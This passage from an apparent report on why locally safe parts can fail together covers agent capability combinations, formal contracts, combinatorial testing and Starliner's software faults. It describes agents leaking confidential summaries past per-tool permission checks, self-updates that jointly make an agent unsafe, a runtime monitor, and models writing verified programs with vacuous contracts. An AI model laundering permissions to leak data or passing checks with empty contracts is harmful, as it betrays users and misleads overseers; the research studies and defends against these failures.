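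Spera argues that a model built only from pairwise links cannot represent a harm that requires two capabilities together. An arrow in such a model means that one capability is enough to produce another. An arrow from "read private files" to "leak" would wrongly flag an agent that only reads files, but without any arrow to "leak" the model would miss the harmful combination too. If every rule needed just one input, separate checks would be enough, because one of the agents could already reach alone anything the two could reach together. Spera concedes that a graph can represent the combination if someone adds an artificial node meaning "both are present", so the limit applies only to graphs without such nodes.

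The theorem refutes the general claim that safe agents always make a safe group, but it shows little more. It assumes a rule with two inputs, from which it follows that a reviewer who sees one input at a time will miss the rule. Spera calls the counterexample intentionally minimal and acknowledges that researchers in logic and security have known about the phenomenon for decades.

Spera also writes that the failure "cannot be patched by better component design", which is a stronger claim than the proof supports. A company could choose a set of capabilities that is safe as a whole, such as everything except sending messages to outsiders, and approve only agents whose capabilities are all in that set. Any group of these agents would be safe, because their pooled capabilities would stay in the set. But the company would have to reject every agent that writes to outsiders, including harmless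 ones. The strictest of the security definitions in the previous section had the same drawback.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that no list of approved agents can include both members of every safe pair without also including both members of some unsafe pair. The proof uses four agents that are each safe alone. A₁ is unsafe with B₁, and A₂ is unsafe with B₂, but A₁ is safe with B₂, and A₂ is safe with B₁. Approving the two safe pairs puts all four agents on the list, which then wrongly approves A₁ with B₁. A shorter list could exclude every unsafe pair, but only by also excluding some safe ones. They state that they are not claiming safe agents are impossible to build.

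Spera's framework also includes a check on the whole group, which pools the capabilities of all the agents and applies the rules to the pool. The check is fast, with a running time proportional to the size of the rulebook. But if nobody has written the rule that private files, web pages and messages together produce a leak, this check passes too.

Spera analysed 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks in which agents used several tools, to see how common rules with several inputs are. In 42.6% of the tasks, at least one step needed several earlier results together. In Spera's example, a travel agent needs the customer's profile, the available flights and the available hotels before it can work out the best price. Most such steps are presumably harmless, so the figure does not measure how often combining capabilities is dangerous. It also depends on an automated rule for spotting these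 steps, and Spera had not yet completed a planned replication on two other benchmarks.

### Limits that travel with the data

Attaching limits to the data instead of the agent can also prevent the leak. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that passes the permission check for every tool, yet reads a confidential document, summarises it and sends the summary outside. The paper calls this permission laundering.

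In this system, every piece of data carries limits on where it may go. When the agent combines two pieces, the result may go only where both could go. Suppose a salary file may go to the user's screen or the personnel folder, and a web page may go to either of those or to an outside email address. A summary of both may go to the screen or the personnel folder, but not to the email address. No later step can add a destination, however many tools the agent uses.

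The system relies on manifests, which describe the tools and their limits. In the researchers' tests, it blocked every attack when experts wrote the manifests, but only 27.3% with naive ones. The researchers limit their claim to data movements visible to the system, and they assume that the manifests are trustworthy. So the rule solves the problem of combining permissions only if someone has already described the individual tools well.

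### Updates that are safe one at a time

The parts of an agent can also change while people are using it, because some harnesses now rewrite their own memory, prompts, skills and tools based on past tasks. Zhang and colleagues give an example of how this could go wrong. One update adds Bob to a group of authorised people in the agent's prompt. Another adds a bank account to its memory. A rule lets authorised people use the account. Bob can use the account only after both updates, because the first alone gives him no account to use and the second alone gives him no authorisation.

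To find out whether such failures happen, the researchers generated updates with existing methods and ran an agent on the same request in four conditions: with the original harness, with each of two updates alone, and with both. A case qualified only if the original harness was safe and the agent remained both safe and useful with each update alone. The STALE benchmark isolates conflicts between code patches in a similar way. The researchers planted no attacks and used one model throughout, Qwen3-32B.

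| Benchmark | Cases | Qualifying cases | Unsafe with both updates | Still unsafe with the researchers' monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo (banking) | 600 | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 2 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | 0 |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 1 |

The 43 failures show that the problem occurs without an attacker, but the percentages are not general rates. The 600 banking cases combine 60 versions of one request, to calculate a refund, with the same ten pairs of updates. The 22 failures therefore involve at most ten different combinations, all of which include the same new tool. The researchers say they did not aim to estimate how common such failures are in deployed systems. An agent may also behave differently when it repeats a task, so a single safe run with one update doesn't prove that the update is safe. The researchers therefore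 inspected the runs for evidence that the violation came from the combination.

Checking every pair of updates can miss failures that appear only when three are combined. Among groups of three in which every single update and every pair was safe, 15 of 138 were unsafe on AgentDojo and 3 of 578 on Agent Security Bench.

Combinations multiply here as they do with telephone features. If an agent has ten memory items, ten prompts or skills, and ten tools, there are 300 ways to pick two items of different kinds and 1,000 ways to pick one of each kind. Adding one more item of any kind adds 120 combinations.

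SHE, a system by other researchers, re-tests the entire harness after each update, as a merge queue does, to avoid testing every combination. It reduced failures on the three benchmarks from 22 to 6, 2 to 1 and 19 to 5. Zhang and colleagues say some failures remain because a test run reveals only the interactions it triggers. The agent may not need the account and Bob's authorisation in the same task until weeks after both updates have passed their tests.

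Their own monitor therefore works while the agent runs. It records combinations of items that may interact, including some seen in earlier runs and others that a small language model flags as plausible. When all the items in a recorded combination are active in the same decision, the monitor checks the agent's next action and blocks it if it is unsafe. It checked 20% to 34% of actions and added 20 to 33 seconds per task. Checking every action left one failure instead of three, but added 81 to 140 seconds per task.

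These results probably overstate how well the monitor works, because it applied the same safety criteria that the researchers used to score the benchmarks. In ordinary use, a monitor has no ready-made test for whether an action is safe.

### Four agents and a loan application

The order in which agents act can matter, as well as what they can reach or do. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 5,760 invented loan applications to groups of four agents: a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. All four ran on the same model with fixed instructions. In one arrangement they took turns, each seeing the earlier opinions, and the last one made the decision. In the other, they judged each application independently and a fifth agent combined their opinions.

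The table shows the share of applications approved. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that a model learns in training.

| Model | Orders tried | Lowest, taking turns | Highest, taking turns | Independent opinions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% | 81.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% | Not reported |

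With the smallest model, the same agents approved about a third of the applications in one order and nearly all in another. Elsewhere the paper gives narrower ranges for the Llama models, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Bajaj and colleagues conclude that safety depends on how agents interact and not on the model's size or alignment (how well its behaviour fits human intentions). Their data support the claim about interaction better than the claim that size and alignment don't matter. With the larger models, the gap between the best and worst order shrank from 59 percentage points to about 21. When the agents worked independently, the small model's group approved 95% of applicants with low credit scores and all the others, which makes it useless for judging risk. The 70B model's group approved 75% of applicants with low scores and 90% of those with high scores. All three models date from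 2024, and the researchers did not vary alignment separately.

Larger models did show one effect that the researchers consider dangerous. Agents taking turns agreed with each other more than 99.9% of the time, against roughly 90% for the small model, and almost never corrected an earlier mistake. The later agents were probably following the earlier ones, because changing the order changed the result, which would not have happened if all four had independently reached the same answer. However, changing the order also changes which agent makes the final decision, which could explain some of the differences.

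The study shows that someone who approves the four sets of instructions still knows little about how many loans the group will grant. The result is not quite a joint failure, because the study measured how many loans each group approved and did not establish that every agent's own opinion was correct.

The researchers compared the arrangements but tested no other remedy. They recommend that developers test a system under different orders and disclose how its agents interact. The number of possible orders grows quickly, from 24 with four agents to 40,320 with eight. A bank that always uses the same order can test only that one, as long as it repeats the test whenever it adds an agent or changes the order.

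## Contracts and proofs that let local checks add up

Few developers have the resources to test every order of eight agents or every mix of thirty harness items. Formal verification is an alternative. Developers write a contract for each part, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that the part's code meets its contract for every permitted input. If the contracts fit together, the separate proofs combine into a proof about the whole system.

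### Parts that run one after another

Verifiers build on a notation from the computer scientist Tony Hoare, {P} C {Q}. As Li and Song (2026) explain in *Natural Language based Specification and Verification*, it means that if command C starts in a state satisfying P, every run of C that finishes ends in a state satisfying Q. P is the precondition, or what C assumes, and Q is the postcondition, or what C guarantees. The rule for running A and then B is:

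```
{P} A {Q}   and   {Q} B {R}   give   {P} A; B {R}
```

If part B relies on part A, B may assume no more than A guarantees. HDFS and Spark violated this condition over the size of compressed files. With written contracts, a reviewer could have found the mismatch by comparing two short lines, without reading either system's code.

The same rule covers function calls. A verifier checks that the caller establishes the called function's precondition before the call, and lets the caller rely only on the postcondition afterwards. It doesn't look inside the called function, so a developer can rewrite that function in any way that still meets its contract without invalidating the proofs about its callers.

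For the price service with its cache, the contracts might look like this:

```
I:  for every item in cache, cache[item] == db[item]

get_price(item)            requires I   ensures I, result == db[item]
update_price(item, price)  requires I   ensures I, db[item] == price
bulk_update(prices)        requires I   ensures I, db holds the new prices
```

`get_price` passes because I guarantees that any cached copy is right, and if the item isn't in the cache, the function stores a fresh copy. `update_price` passes because it deletes the copy that its change would make stale. `bulk_update` fails because it doesn't clear the cache, which can leave I false when it finishes. The verifier can detect this from one line of code and the definition of I, without looking at `get_price` or running the two functions together.

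Worker A would have had to write I down, because without it nobody can prove that `get_price` returns the current price. Worker B, whose copy had no cache, might have left I out of the contract for `bulk_update`. Then `bulk_update` would pass, but the verifier would reject any code that called `get_price` after `bulk_update`, because nothing would guarantee that I still held. B's mistake could still go undetected if the callers were external programs that nobody verified.

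### Parts that run at the same time

These checks assume that nothing else touches the data while a function runs. If two functions overlap, even the two that passed can leave a stale price:

| Step | `get_price("x")` | `update_price("x", 80)` | Database | Cache |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Reads 100 from the database | | 100 | Empty |
| 2 | | Writes 80 to the database | 80 | Empty |
| 3 | | Deletes the cached copy, but there is none yet | 80 | Empty |
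| 4 | Stores 100 in the cache | | 80 | 100 |

When parts run at the same time, each part's contract must also state what it assumes the others will do while it runs. `get_price` assumes that nothing changes a price between when it reads the price and when it stores it, but `update_price` doesn't guarantee that. A lock that lets only one function run at a time would fix the problem. Proofs that check each part's assumptions against the other parts' guarantees are called assume-guarantee reasoning.

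The difficulty is that the assumptions can be circular. Suppose part X repeatedly copies Y's number, Y repeatedly copies X's, and both numbers start at 0. X can guarantee that its number will always be 0 if Y's is, and Y can guarantee the same about X. It seems to follow that both numbers are always 0, which is true. But X can also guarantee that its number will eventually be 1 if Y's will, and Y can guarantee the same about X. By the same argument, both numbers should reach 1, but they stay at 0 forever.

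Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport gave a condition that separates the two cases in *Conjoining Specifications* (1995). Each part must keep its guarantee for at least one step longer than its assumption holds. If both numbers have been 0 so far, each part copies a 0 and keeps its guarantee for one more step, so neither can be the first to break its guarantee. This reasoning fails for "eventually 1", because a part that hasn't reached 1 yet has not broken its guarantee at any particular moment. The assumptions must therefore be safety properties, meaning requirements that can only be broken at a definite point in time. Many useful guarantees, such as "every request eventually gets an answer", are not safety properties and need a separate argument.

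The price-cache problem also occurs in hardware. Each processor keeps its own copies of data from shared memory, and a coherence protocol stops these copies from going stale. Proofs of such protocols usually depend on finding one large invariant for the entire system. *Towards composable proofs of cache coherence protocols* (2026) instead verifies two simpler protocols, MI and SI, separately, then uses those proofs to prove the standard MSI protocol correct.

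### Two queues that are each correct

The choice of local requirement matters too, as it did with the security definitions. *Linearizability* (1990), by Maurice Herlihy and Jeannette Wing, gives a well-known example in which two processes share two queues, p and q, and each queue must hand out items in the order it received them.

| Process A | Process B |
| --- | --- |
| Puts x in p | Puts y in q |
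| Puts x in q | Puts y in p |
| Takes y from p | Takes x from q |

One possible requirement is sequential consistency. It asks whether someone could arrange all the operations in a single order that respects each process's own sequence and in which the queues behave properly. Queue p passes if B put y in before A put x in. Queue q passes if A put x in before B put y in. But no single order works for both queues:

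```
B puts y in p   before   A puts x in p    (p handed out y first)
A puts x in p   before   A puts x in q    (A's own sequence)
A puts x in q   before   B puts y in q    (q handed out x first)
B puts y in q   before   B puts y in p    (B's own sequence)
```

The last line leads back to the first, so every operation would have to come before itself. If two reviewers each checked one queue, both would be right to approve it, but the two queues together would still be inconsistent.

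Linearizability is a stricter requirement. Each operation must appear to take effect at a single instant between its start and its end. The operations are then ordered by clock time, and that order can't be circular, so at least one queue must fail its own check. For example, if the operations ran one at a time, row by row, with A first in each row, then p received x before y and was wrong to hand out y first, whatever q did. Herlihy and Wing proved that a system is linearizable exactly when every object in it is, so a reviewer can check one object at a time.

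The theorem does not cover relations between objects. Even if the database and the cache are each linearizable, the race in the previous table can still happen, because it occurs between an operation on one and an operation on the other. Someone still has to state and check the invariant that connects them.

### Bugs in verified systems

A proof that code is correct holds only if its assumptions about everything outside that code are true. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) searched three formally verified distributed systems for bugs and found 16. Most arose where verified code met unverified code, because the surrounding software violated the proofs' assumptions.

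Some faults were in the specifications. One of the three systems, IronFleet, keeps copies of the same data on several machines. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) reports that IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, although the code did so. Fonseca's team used a small patch to turn off the removal of duplicate requests, and the broken program still passed verification. The paper also cites a later tool, IronSpec, which found ten specification bugs in six verified systems. Each bug let an incorrect program pass verification.

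The verifier itself can be wrong. IronFleet's developers wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan (2026), in *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny*, note that nobody had proved Dafny's verifier or compiler correct, and that people had found bugs in both that undermined their guarantees. They show that developers can build such tools and prove them correct.

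An assumption can also be too narrow. *AutoSOUP* (Amusuo, Le Lievre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that writes records into a list with ten slots. Its loop runs once too often, so a count of ten makes it write eleven records. The count comes from another function, which the engineer leaves out of the proof and replaces with an assumption. If the engineer assumes a count below ten, the proof succeeds despite the bug. If the assumption allows a count of ten, the proof fails and exposes the bug. Ariane's engineers made a similar mistake when they assumed that the horizontal bias would stay small.

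The tool AutoSOUP starts with loose assumptions about the code around a function and tightens one only to rule out an alarm about a fault that seems impossible in practice. It then checks the tightened assumption against the actual surrounding code. In tests on components from four embedded operating systems, it verified 93% of the targets and exposed two thirds of the vulnerabilities in the evaluation. Its proofs cover loops only up to a chosen number of repetitions.

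### Can language models write the contracts?

Contracts could make part-by-part review of AI-written code sound, but writing them is slow. Amusuo and colleagues cite an AWS report in which engineers verified about 1,500 lines of code per person-month.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local Success Does Not Compose*, tested whether language models could do this work. Their benchmark, DafnyCOMP, has 400 programs of two to five functions, of which 300 are chains in which each function's output is the next one's input. With eight attempts at each chain, the best model succeeded on only 2% of them, and most models on less than 1%. Leading models had verified more than 58% of the programs in earlier single-function benchmarks.

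Those figures replace a more widely quoted pair, the 99% and 7% contrasted on the project page for *Local Success Does Not Compose*. The 99% is the share of answers with correct Dafny grammar, and the 7% is the best verification score in the 2025 preprint, an earlier version of the study. The preprint also gives an average verification rate of 3.69%, but the scores it lists for the 13 models average about 1.3%.

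DafnyCOMP differs from the single-function benchmarks in more than the number of functions. According to the preprint, the team removed the contracts from verified programs and asked the models to rewrite them. DafnyBench, one of the single-function benchmarks, leaves the contracts in place and removes only hints that help the verifier find its proof. *DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues, 2024) reported a best score of 68%, and *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports about 89% for a newer model. DafnyCOMP's functions were also chosen for their complexity. Its programs need a median of seven loop invariants (conditions that stay true on every pass through a loop), compared with an average of two in DafnyBench.

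Accumulated error might therefore account for much of the drop. The chains average 3.2 functions, so a model with a 58% chance of getting each function right, independently of the others, would get about 17% of the programs right, far above 2%. But if the harder task cut its success to 30% per function, it would get about 2%. Separating the two explanations would require testing the same functions one at a time, with their contracts removed.

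Some failures clearly involved the connections between functions. In one, a model wrote a contract for a function that adds up a number's digits but left out the guarantee that the result is never negative. The next function required a non-negative input, so the verifier rejected the program even though both functions were correct. Xu and colleagues put 39.2% of 900 failures in this general category. In these cases the code worked but the contracts weren't good enough, and the verifier caught the problem. The figure therefore doesn't show how often functions written by AI clash when they run.

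### Specification, code and proof as three stages

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for verified programming, with 1,006 competitive-programming problems for Rust and the Verus verifier. It tests models separately on writing a specification from an English description, writing the code, and proving that the code meets a specification, and also tests them on doing all three end to end. The table compares the end-to-end score with the product of the three separate scores, the baseline for accumulated error.

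| Model | Specification | Code | Proof | Product | End to end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.16% | 97.51% | 13.82% | 7.7% | 6.76% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.24% | 95.43% | 12.52% | 3.3% | 3.58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.56% | 94.14% | 12.92% | 2.7% | 3.68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.30% | 93.84% | 13.52% | 2.2% | 3.48% |

GPT-5.5 scores less than a point below its product, and the other models score above theirs. Weak individual stages therefore explain nearly all of the sharp drop, which Xie and colleagues interpret as a failure to combine the stages. This comparison could still hide some trouble in combining the stages if the same problems are easy at every stage.

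The proof scores are also for a single attempt. On a subset of 200 problems, GPT-5.5 reached 48.5% when it could revise its proof up to ten times using the verifier's error messages. At that rate, with the other two stages unchanged, the product of the three stages' rates would be about 27%.

### Contracts in ordinary English

Li and Song tried replacing formal contracts with English summaries. Their system, NLForge, looks for memory errors in C programs, such as using memory that the program has already freed. A language model summarises each function, starting with those that call no others. A summary might include the requirement that a pointer "must not have been previously freed". The model then checks each function using its code and the summaries of the functions it calls. For comparison, they also gave the same model the entire program in one prompt.

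In the table, the first number in each pair is for checking the entire program at once, and the second is for checking it function by function. Juliet is a collection of simple artificial tests.

| Test set | Model | False alarms | Missed bugs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Juliet | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 153 / 96 | 0 / 0 |
| Juliet | Qwen3.5-27B | 63 / 137 | 44 / 31 |
| Juliet | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 307 / 183 | 4 / 25 |
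| Data structures | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 110 / 206 | 13 / 6 |
| Data structures | Qwen3.5-27B | 42 / 139 | 130 / 57 |
| Data structures | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 176 / 177 | 26 / 65 |

The Juliet figures are provisional because the paper describes those experiments as still running. The paper also defines a "positive" result inconsistently, but its discussion and scoring are consistent with the interpretation used here.

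The clearest gain was on a third set, which includes code from real programs such as OpenSSL. Missed bugs there fell from 84 to 32 across the three models, and false alarms from 12 to 10. Over all three sets, missed bugs fell from 301 to 216, but false alarms rose from 863 to 948. Summaries seem to help models follow a fact from one function to another. But nobody has proved that the summaries are right, and Li and Song warn that a mistake in one can spread to every function that relies on it. CPAchecker, a traditional verifier, made no mistakes on the benchmarks but left 247 cases undecided.

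### Contracts that verify and promise almost nothing

A verifier will also accept a formal contract that requires almost nothing. Silva and colleagues describe a program that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its contract requires only that the answer be at least 0. If the ladder's one rung is at height 463 and the maximum step is 1, the right answer is 462, but a program that always returns 0 also meets the contract.

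The tool DafnyCert finds weak contracts by making small changes to a program and looking for a version that still verifies but gives a different answer. It can also prove that a contract is strong, meaning that it allows exactly one answer for each input, by using the verifier to show from the contract alone that two calls with the same input must return the same result. Of 3,910 verified functions from two public benchmarks, 3,323 (85%) had weak contracts. In the larger benchmark, 70.2% of the single-function programs with contracts labeled "strong" had weak ones. A weak contract isn't always a mistake, since some tasks have several acceptable answers. A strong contract can still require the wrong answer.

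Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, found an extreme case when they rebuilt another team's system for writing Dafny programs, using Claude Opus 4.7. The verifier accepted 99.1% of its programs on a set of simple coding tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. The verifier had shown, for instance, that they would finish running, but not that their answers were right. Most of the answers were right, since 92.6% of the programs passed the basic tests, but the proofs did little to ensure this.

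Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a separately written specification. Vempaty and colleagues caution that a postcondition without such a reference can still be meaningful. Their own system requires the reference, yet 11.48% of its fully verified programs on one benchmark and 14.82% on another failed hidden tests. Possible causes include weak specifications, errors in translating the programs into Rust, and errors in the tests.

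Checks often expose a weak contract inside a program, because a caller that needs more than the contract guarantees will fail its own check, as happened after the digit-adding function. No caller inside the proof depends on the contract for the entire program, so a gap there, like the one in IronFleet, causes no check to fail. Xie and colleagues looked for such gaps by turning postconditions into small programs and running them on wrong answers. They found 60 incomplete postconditions in the benchmark after human experts had reviewed its specifications. One was for a task that asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list. It should have required each position to be −1, for "not found", or at least 0, but it accepted −9 and −8.

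## Testing the assembled system

Each run of the assembled system tests only one input, but it involves every part, along with any unstated assumptions. A tester who changes prices in bulk and then looks one up can see that the answer is wrong without knowing that the service has a cache. A proof can cover every input, but only for the properties somebody wrote down and the environment they modelled.

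Testing every combination of parts can take too many runs. A system of n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ subsets. For 34 parts, that makes 561 pairs and about 17 billion subsets. Likewise, 34 on/off settings have about 17 billion configurations. Testing them all at one per second would take more than 500 years.

### Covering every pair with four tests

Combinatorial testing gives up on trying every configuration and instead makes sure that every small combination of values appears in at least one test. Its main tool is the covering array, a table with one row per test and one column per setting. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), give an array for three switches. Here it is for an imaginary version of the price service with three settings:

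| Test | Caching | Bulk updates | Discounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

In any two columns, all four combinations of on and off appear, so four tests cover every pair of values. Testing every configuration would take eight. If someone looks up a price in each test, changes it (in bulk, if the setting allows) and looks it up again, test 4 will expose the stale price. But no test has all three settings on, so these tests would miss a fault that needs all three.

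The reduction in tests grows with the size of the system. For ten on/off settings, 13 tests cover every combination of values for any three settings, while testing every configuration takes 1,024. For 34 settings, 33 tests give the same coverage, because each test exercises all 5,984 groups of three settings at once.

In general, the number of tests grows in proportion to vᵗ·log n, where n is the number of settings, v is the number of values each can take, and t is the size of the combinations to cover. The number of tests therefore grows much faster with the size of the combinations than with the number of settings. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker (2008) needed 444 tests to cover every three-way combination of 20 settings with five values each. Covering every four-way combination took 3,019 tests, and adding ten more settings raised that only to 3,749.

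After a test fails, the tester still has to find the cause by varying the settings or reading the code. One test of 34 settings contains 561 pairs of values, and any of them could be responsible.

### How many conditions a failure needs

Testing every combination of three conditions is little use if failures usually need ten conditions at once. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted how many conditions it took to trigger each of 329 errors that NASA staff had reported while developing and integrating a large scientific data system. Kuhn (2012) gives a two-condition example, in which a device failed only when its altitude adjustment was set to 0 metres and its flow to less than 2.2 litres a minute.

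The 2004 paper compared the NASA system with recalled medical devices, the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server. The table uses figures from the 2010 guide to show the percentage of failures that needed at most a given number of conditions.

| Conditions | Medical devices | Browser | Server | NASA system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 |
| Up to 2 | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 |
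| Up to 3 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 |
| Up to 4 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 |
| Up to 5 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 100 |
| Up to 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

No failure needed more than six conditions, and some of those counted as six may have needed fewer, because the researchers counted cautiously when a report was unclear. Most failures need one or two conditions, and progressively fewer need three or more, a pattern NIST calls the interaction rule. If the rule holds for a system, a few hundred or a few thousand tests can cover nearly all the combinations that matter.

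However, the evidence is biased toward simple failures. Only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls came with enough detail to count the conditions, and a simple failure is probably easier to describe fully than a complicated one. The figures also cover only failures that somebody noticed, and a fault that needs ten rare conditions may never have caused one.

The number of conditions that trigger a failure can also differ from the number of parts involved. Kuhn and colleagues count the loss of Ariane 5 as a failure with a single condition, a higher horizontal velocity than Ariane 4's. One test at the right velocity would have exposed the fault, but a covering array contains only the values that testers put in. An array built from Ariane 4's flights would have covered every combination of those values and missed the fault. For a quantity like velocity, testers must also divide the possible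 values into a few ranges and assume that the system treats all values in a range alike.

The paper warns that the method may work less well for software that depends on the order of events. For example, the race between `get_price` and `update_price` needs four steps in a particular order but no unusual setting. Testers can cover orders too, using arrays described in a chapter of the 2010 guide. If eight agents take turns, there are 40,320 possible orders, but testing one order and its reverse covers every pair of agents in both orders. Load is harder to include. The collapse of Amazon's lease manager needed a huge number of leases to expire together, which would not happen in a small test with the same settings.

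### Evidence since 2004

NIST says in *Combinatorial testing* that nobody has found a failure involving more than six factors since the original studies. Raunak, Kuhn and colleagues (2024), in *Combinatorial testing for building reliable systems*, report that the method detects nearly as many faults as exhaustive testing with 20 to 700 times fewer tests. Both claims come from NIST, which distributes the tools, and its page *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* cautions that there is "no guarantee of finding all defects".

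Other evidence shows that testing pairs alone is not enough. In network security products, only 62% of failures needed two conditions or fewer. Kuhn and colleagues also tested 41 versions of a module from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with a planted fault. Tests that covered every pair exposed 53% of the faults, and exposing them all required covering five-way combinations. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that some groups of three agent updates were unsafe although every pair in them was safe.

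It is less certain that six is a real upper limit. Kuhn and colleagues examined 7,685 decision points in avionics software and found that 19 of them (about 0.25%) depended on more than six variables, including one that depended on 19. A fault at such a point could involve more than six variables, though it need not. The counts of failures also come from conventional programs. An AI agent's instructions and memory are free text, which has no short list of settings to put in the columns.

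### Starliner's missing minutes

Testers can also split a long run into segments, but a fault in one segment may not cause a failure until the next. On 20 December 2019, Boeing launched an uncrewed Starliner capsule toward the International Space Station on an Atlas V rocket. The capsule sets its mission timer from the rocket's clock. According to NASA, the rocket sets the correct time only during the terminal count, the last phase of the countdown, but a coding error made Starliner read the clock before then.

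Starliner's timer was 11 hours off, according to SpaceNews. After separating from the rocket, the capsule was supposed to fire its engines to reach a stable orbit, but its software calculated that the firing had happened hours earlier and skipped it. Controllers had to command the firing from the ground, and trouble with the radio link delayed them. By then the capsule had used too much fuel to dock with the station, so it returned to Earth after two days.

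Starliner read the clock at the wrong time, so the fault lay in one part, as it did in the Mars Climate Orbiter's ground program. The fault was hard to see because it had no visible effect until the capsule was flying alone. Boeing and the rocket's maker, United Launch Alliance, had simulated the launch together but ended the simulation at separation. The engine firing that Starliner skipped was due about half an hour after lift-off. John Mulholland, who managed the programme for Boeing, told reporters that running the test "a number of minutes longer" would have exposed the error (Spaceflight Now, *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems*).

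Mulholland denied that the team had taken shortcuts. A single run from launch to docking takes more than 25 hours, and the engineers thought it more logical to test the mission in pieces. According to *Boeing defends Starliner space capsule ground tests after problematic debut flight*, members of NASA's safety advisory panel were surprised and said that a full test with the rocket might have caught the problems.

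Starliner had a second fault that a longer test alone would not have found. Before re-entry, its crew module separates from its service module, which then fires its own thrusters to move away. The thruster controller needs one map of thrusters and valves for the joined spacecraft and another for the service module alone, but the interface documents mentioned only the first. Boeing tested the software with an emulator because the real controller was away for engine tests, and the emulator did not reveal that the second map was missing. With the wrong map, the service module could have struck the crew module and damaged its heat shield.

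Engineers found this fault while Starliner was in orbit, because the timer error had led them to look for others. They ran the sequence on the real controller and transmitted a correction about three hours before landing. According to The Space Review, Boeing executive Jim Chilton doubted that they would have found it otherwise.

A joint NASA and Boeing review made 80 recommendations. According to NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020), 21 of them concerned testing and simulation, including an end-to-end test before every flight. Boeing also decided to specify which hardware must be in the laboratory for each test. Before the second uncrewed flight, the teams ran a five-day rehearsal that began 26 hours before the simulated launch and continued through docking, undocking and landing. NASA says they repeated it before the first crewed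 flight.

### Releasing to a few users first

Even a long rehearsal uses data and behaviour that its designers chose. Companies that run online services can also test a new version on real users through a staged release. Developers give the new version to perhaps 1% of users and compare its errors and delays with those of the old version. They extend it to more users in steps if it does no worse, and otherwise switch everyone back, so that a fault affects only a few people.

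The chance that this reveals a fault depends on how many requests the small group makes. If a fault spoils one request in 10,000, the chance that it appears at least once in 1,000 requests is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 requests.

Some faults also depend on how many users have the new version. The service described earlier had an always-safe load of 500 requests a second with one retry and about 333 with two. Suppose it receives 400 requests a second, and developers release a client that retries twice instead of once. With 1% of clients updated, the safe load is still about 498, so the early stages of the release would look fine. The safe load drops below 400 only when more than half of the clients have the new version. A staged release also makes old and new versions run side by side, so it can trigger the mismatches between versions described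 earlier, though it does so while few users are affected.

Continuous monitoring keeps testing the system after the release is complete. The price service could compare one lookup in every thousand with the database and alert its developers when the two differ. This would catch the stale price even if no one had thought of bulk updates, though some customers would see wrong prices first. Monitoring needs data from the running system, which Mars Polar Lander did not send during its descent. A monitor that acts automatically is also one more part that can interact badly with the others, as Amazon's health checks did when they removed working equipment.

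### Knowing what the right answer is

Each of these tests requires a statement of what the whole system should do. Testers call the difficulty of supplying one the oracle problem. Kuhn and colleagues point out that generating 1,000 inputs helps little if the tester doesn't know what the system should produce for each.

The easiest approach is to look only for crashes, but this would miss the stale price. Developers can also add assertions, which are checks in the code, such as one that a returned price matches the database. In a study of smart cards, assertions found 80–90% of errors. Another option is to write a formal model of the system and have a program work out the expected results from it. For the collision-avoidance module, writing the model took time and expertise, but the researchers then generated and ran 17,000 tests in a few minutes.

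Testers can sometimes check a relationship without knowing the correct answer, as Tang and colleagues did when they required data written through Spark or Hive to come back unchanged. STPA can help by listing the states that a system must never reach. Merge queues only rerun tests that developers have already written. Starliner was an easy case because anyone watching a simulated flight would have seen that the capsule failed to reach its orbit. For a program that summarises evidence or sets loan terms, people may disagree about what counts as correct, and a complete run can't settle that disagreement.

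### Systems that cannot be tried out first

Some systems are too dangerous to run in full before people depend on them, and others operate only in places where nobody can test them. A company can't test whether an AI assistant will send private files to strangers by using real files and real strangers. It has to build a copy of the assistant's surroundings, and the copy may lack the detail that matters, as Boeing's emulator did.

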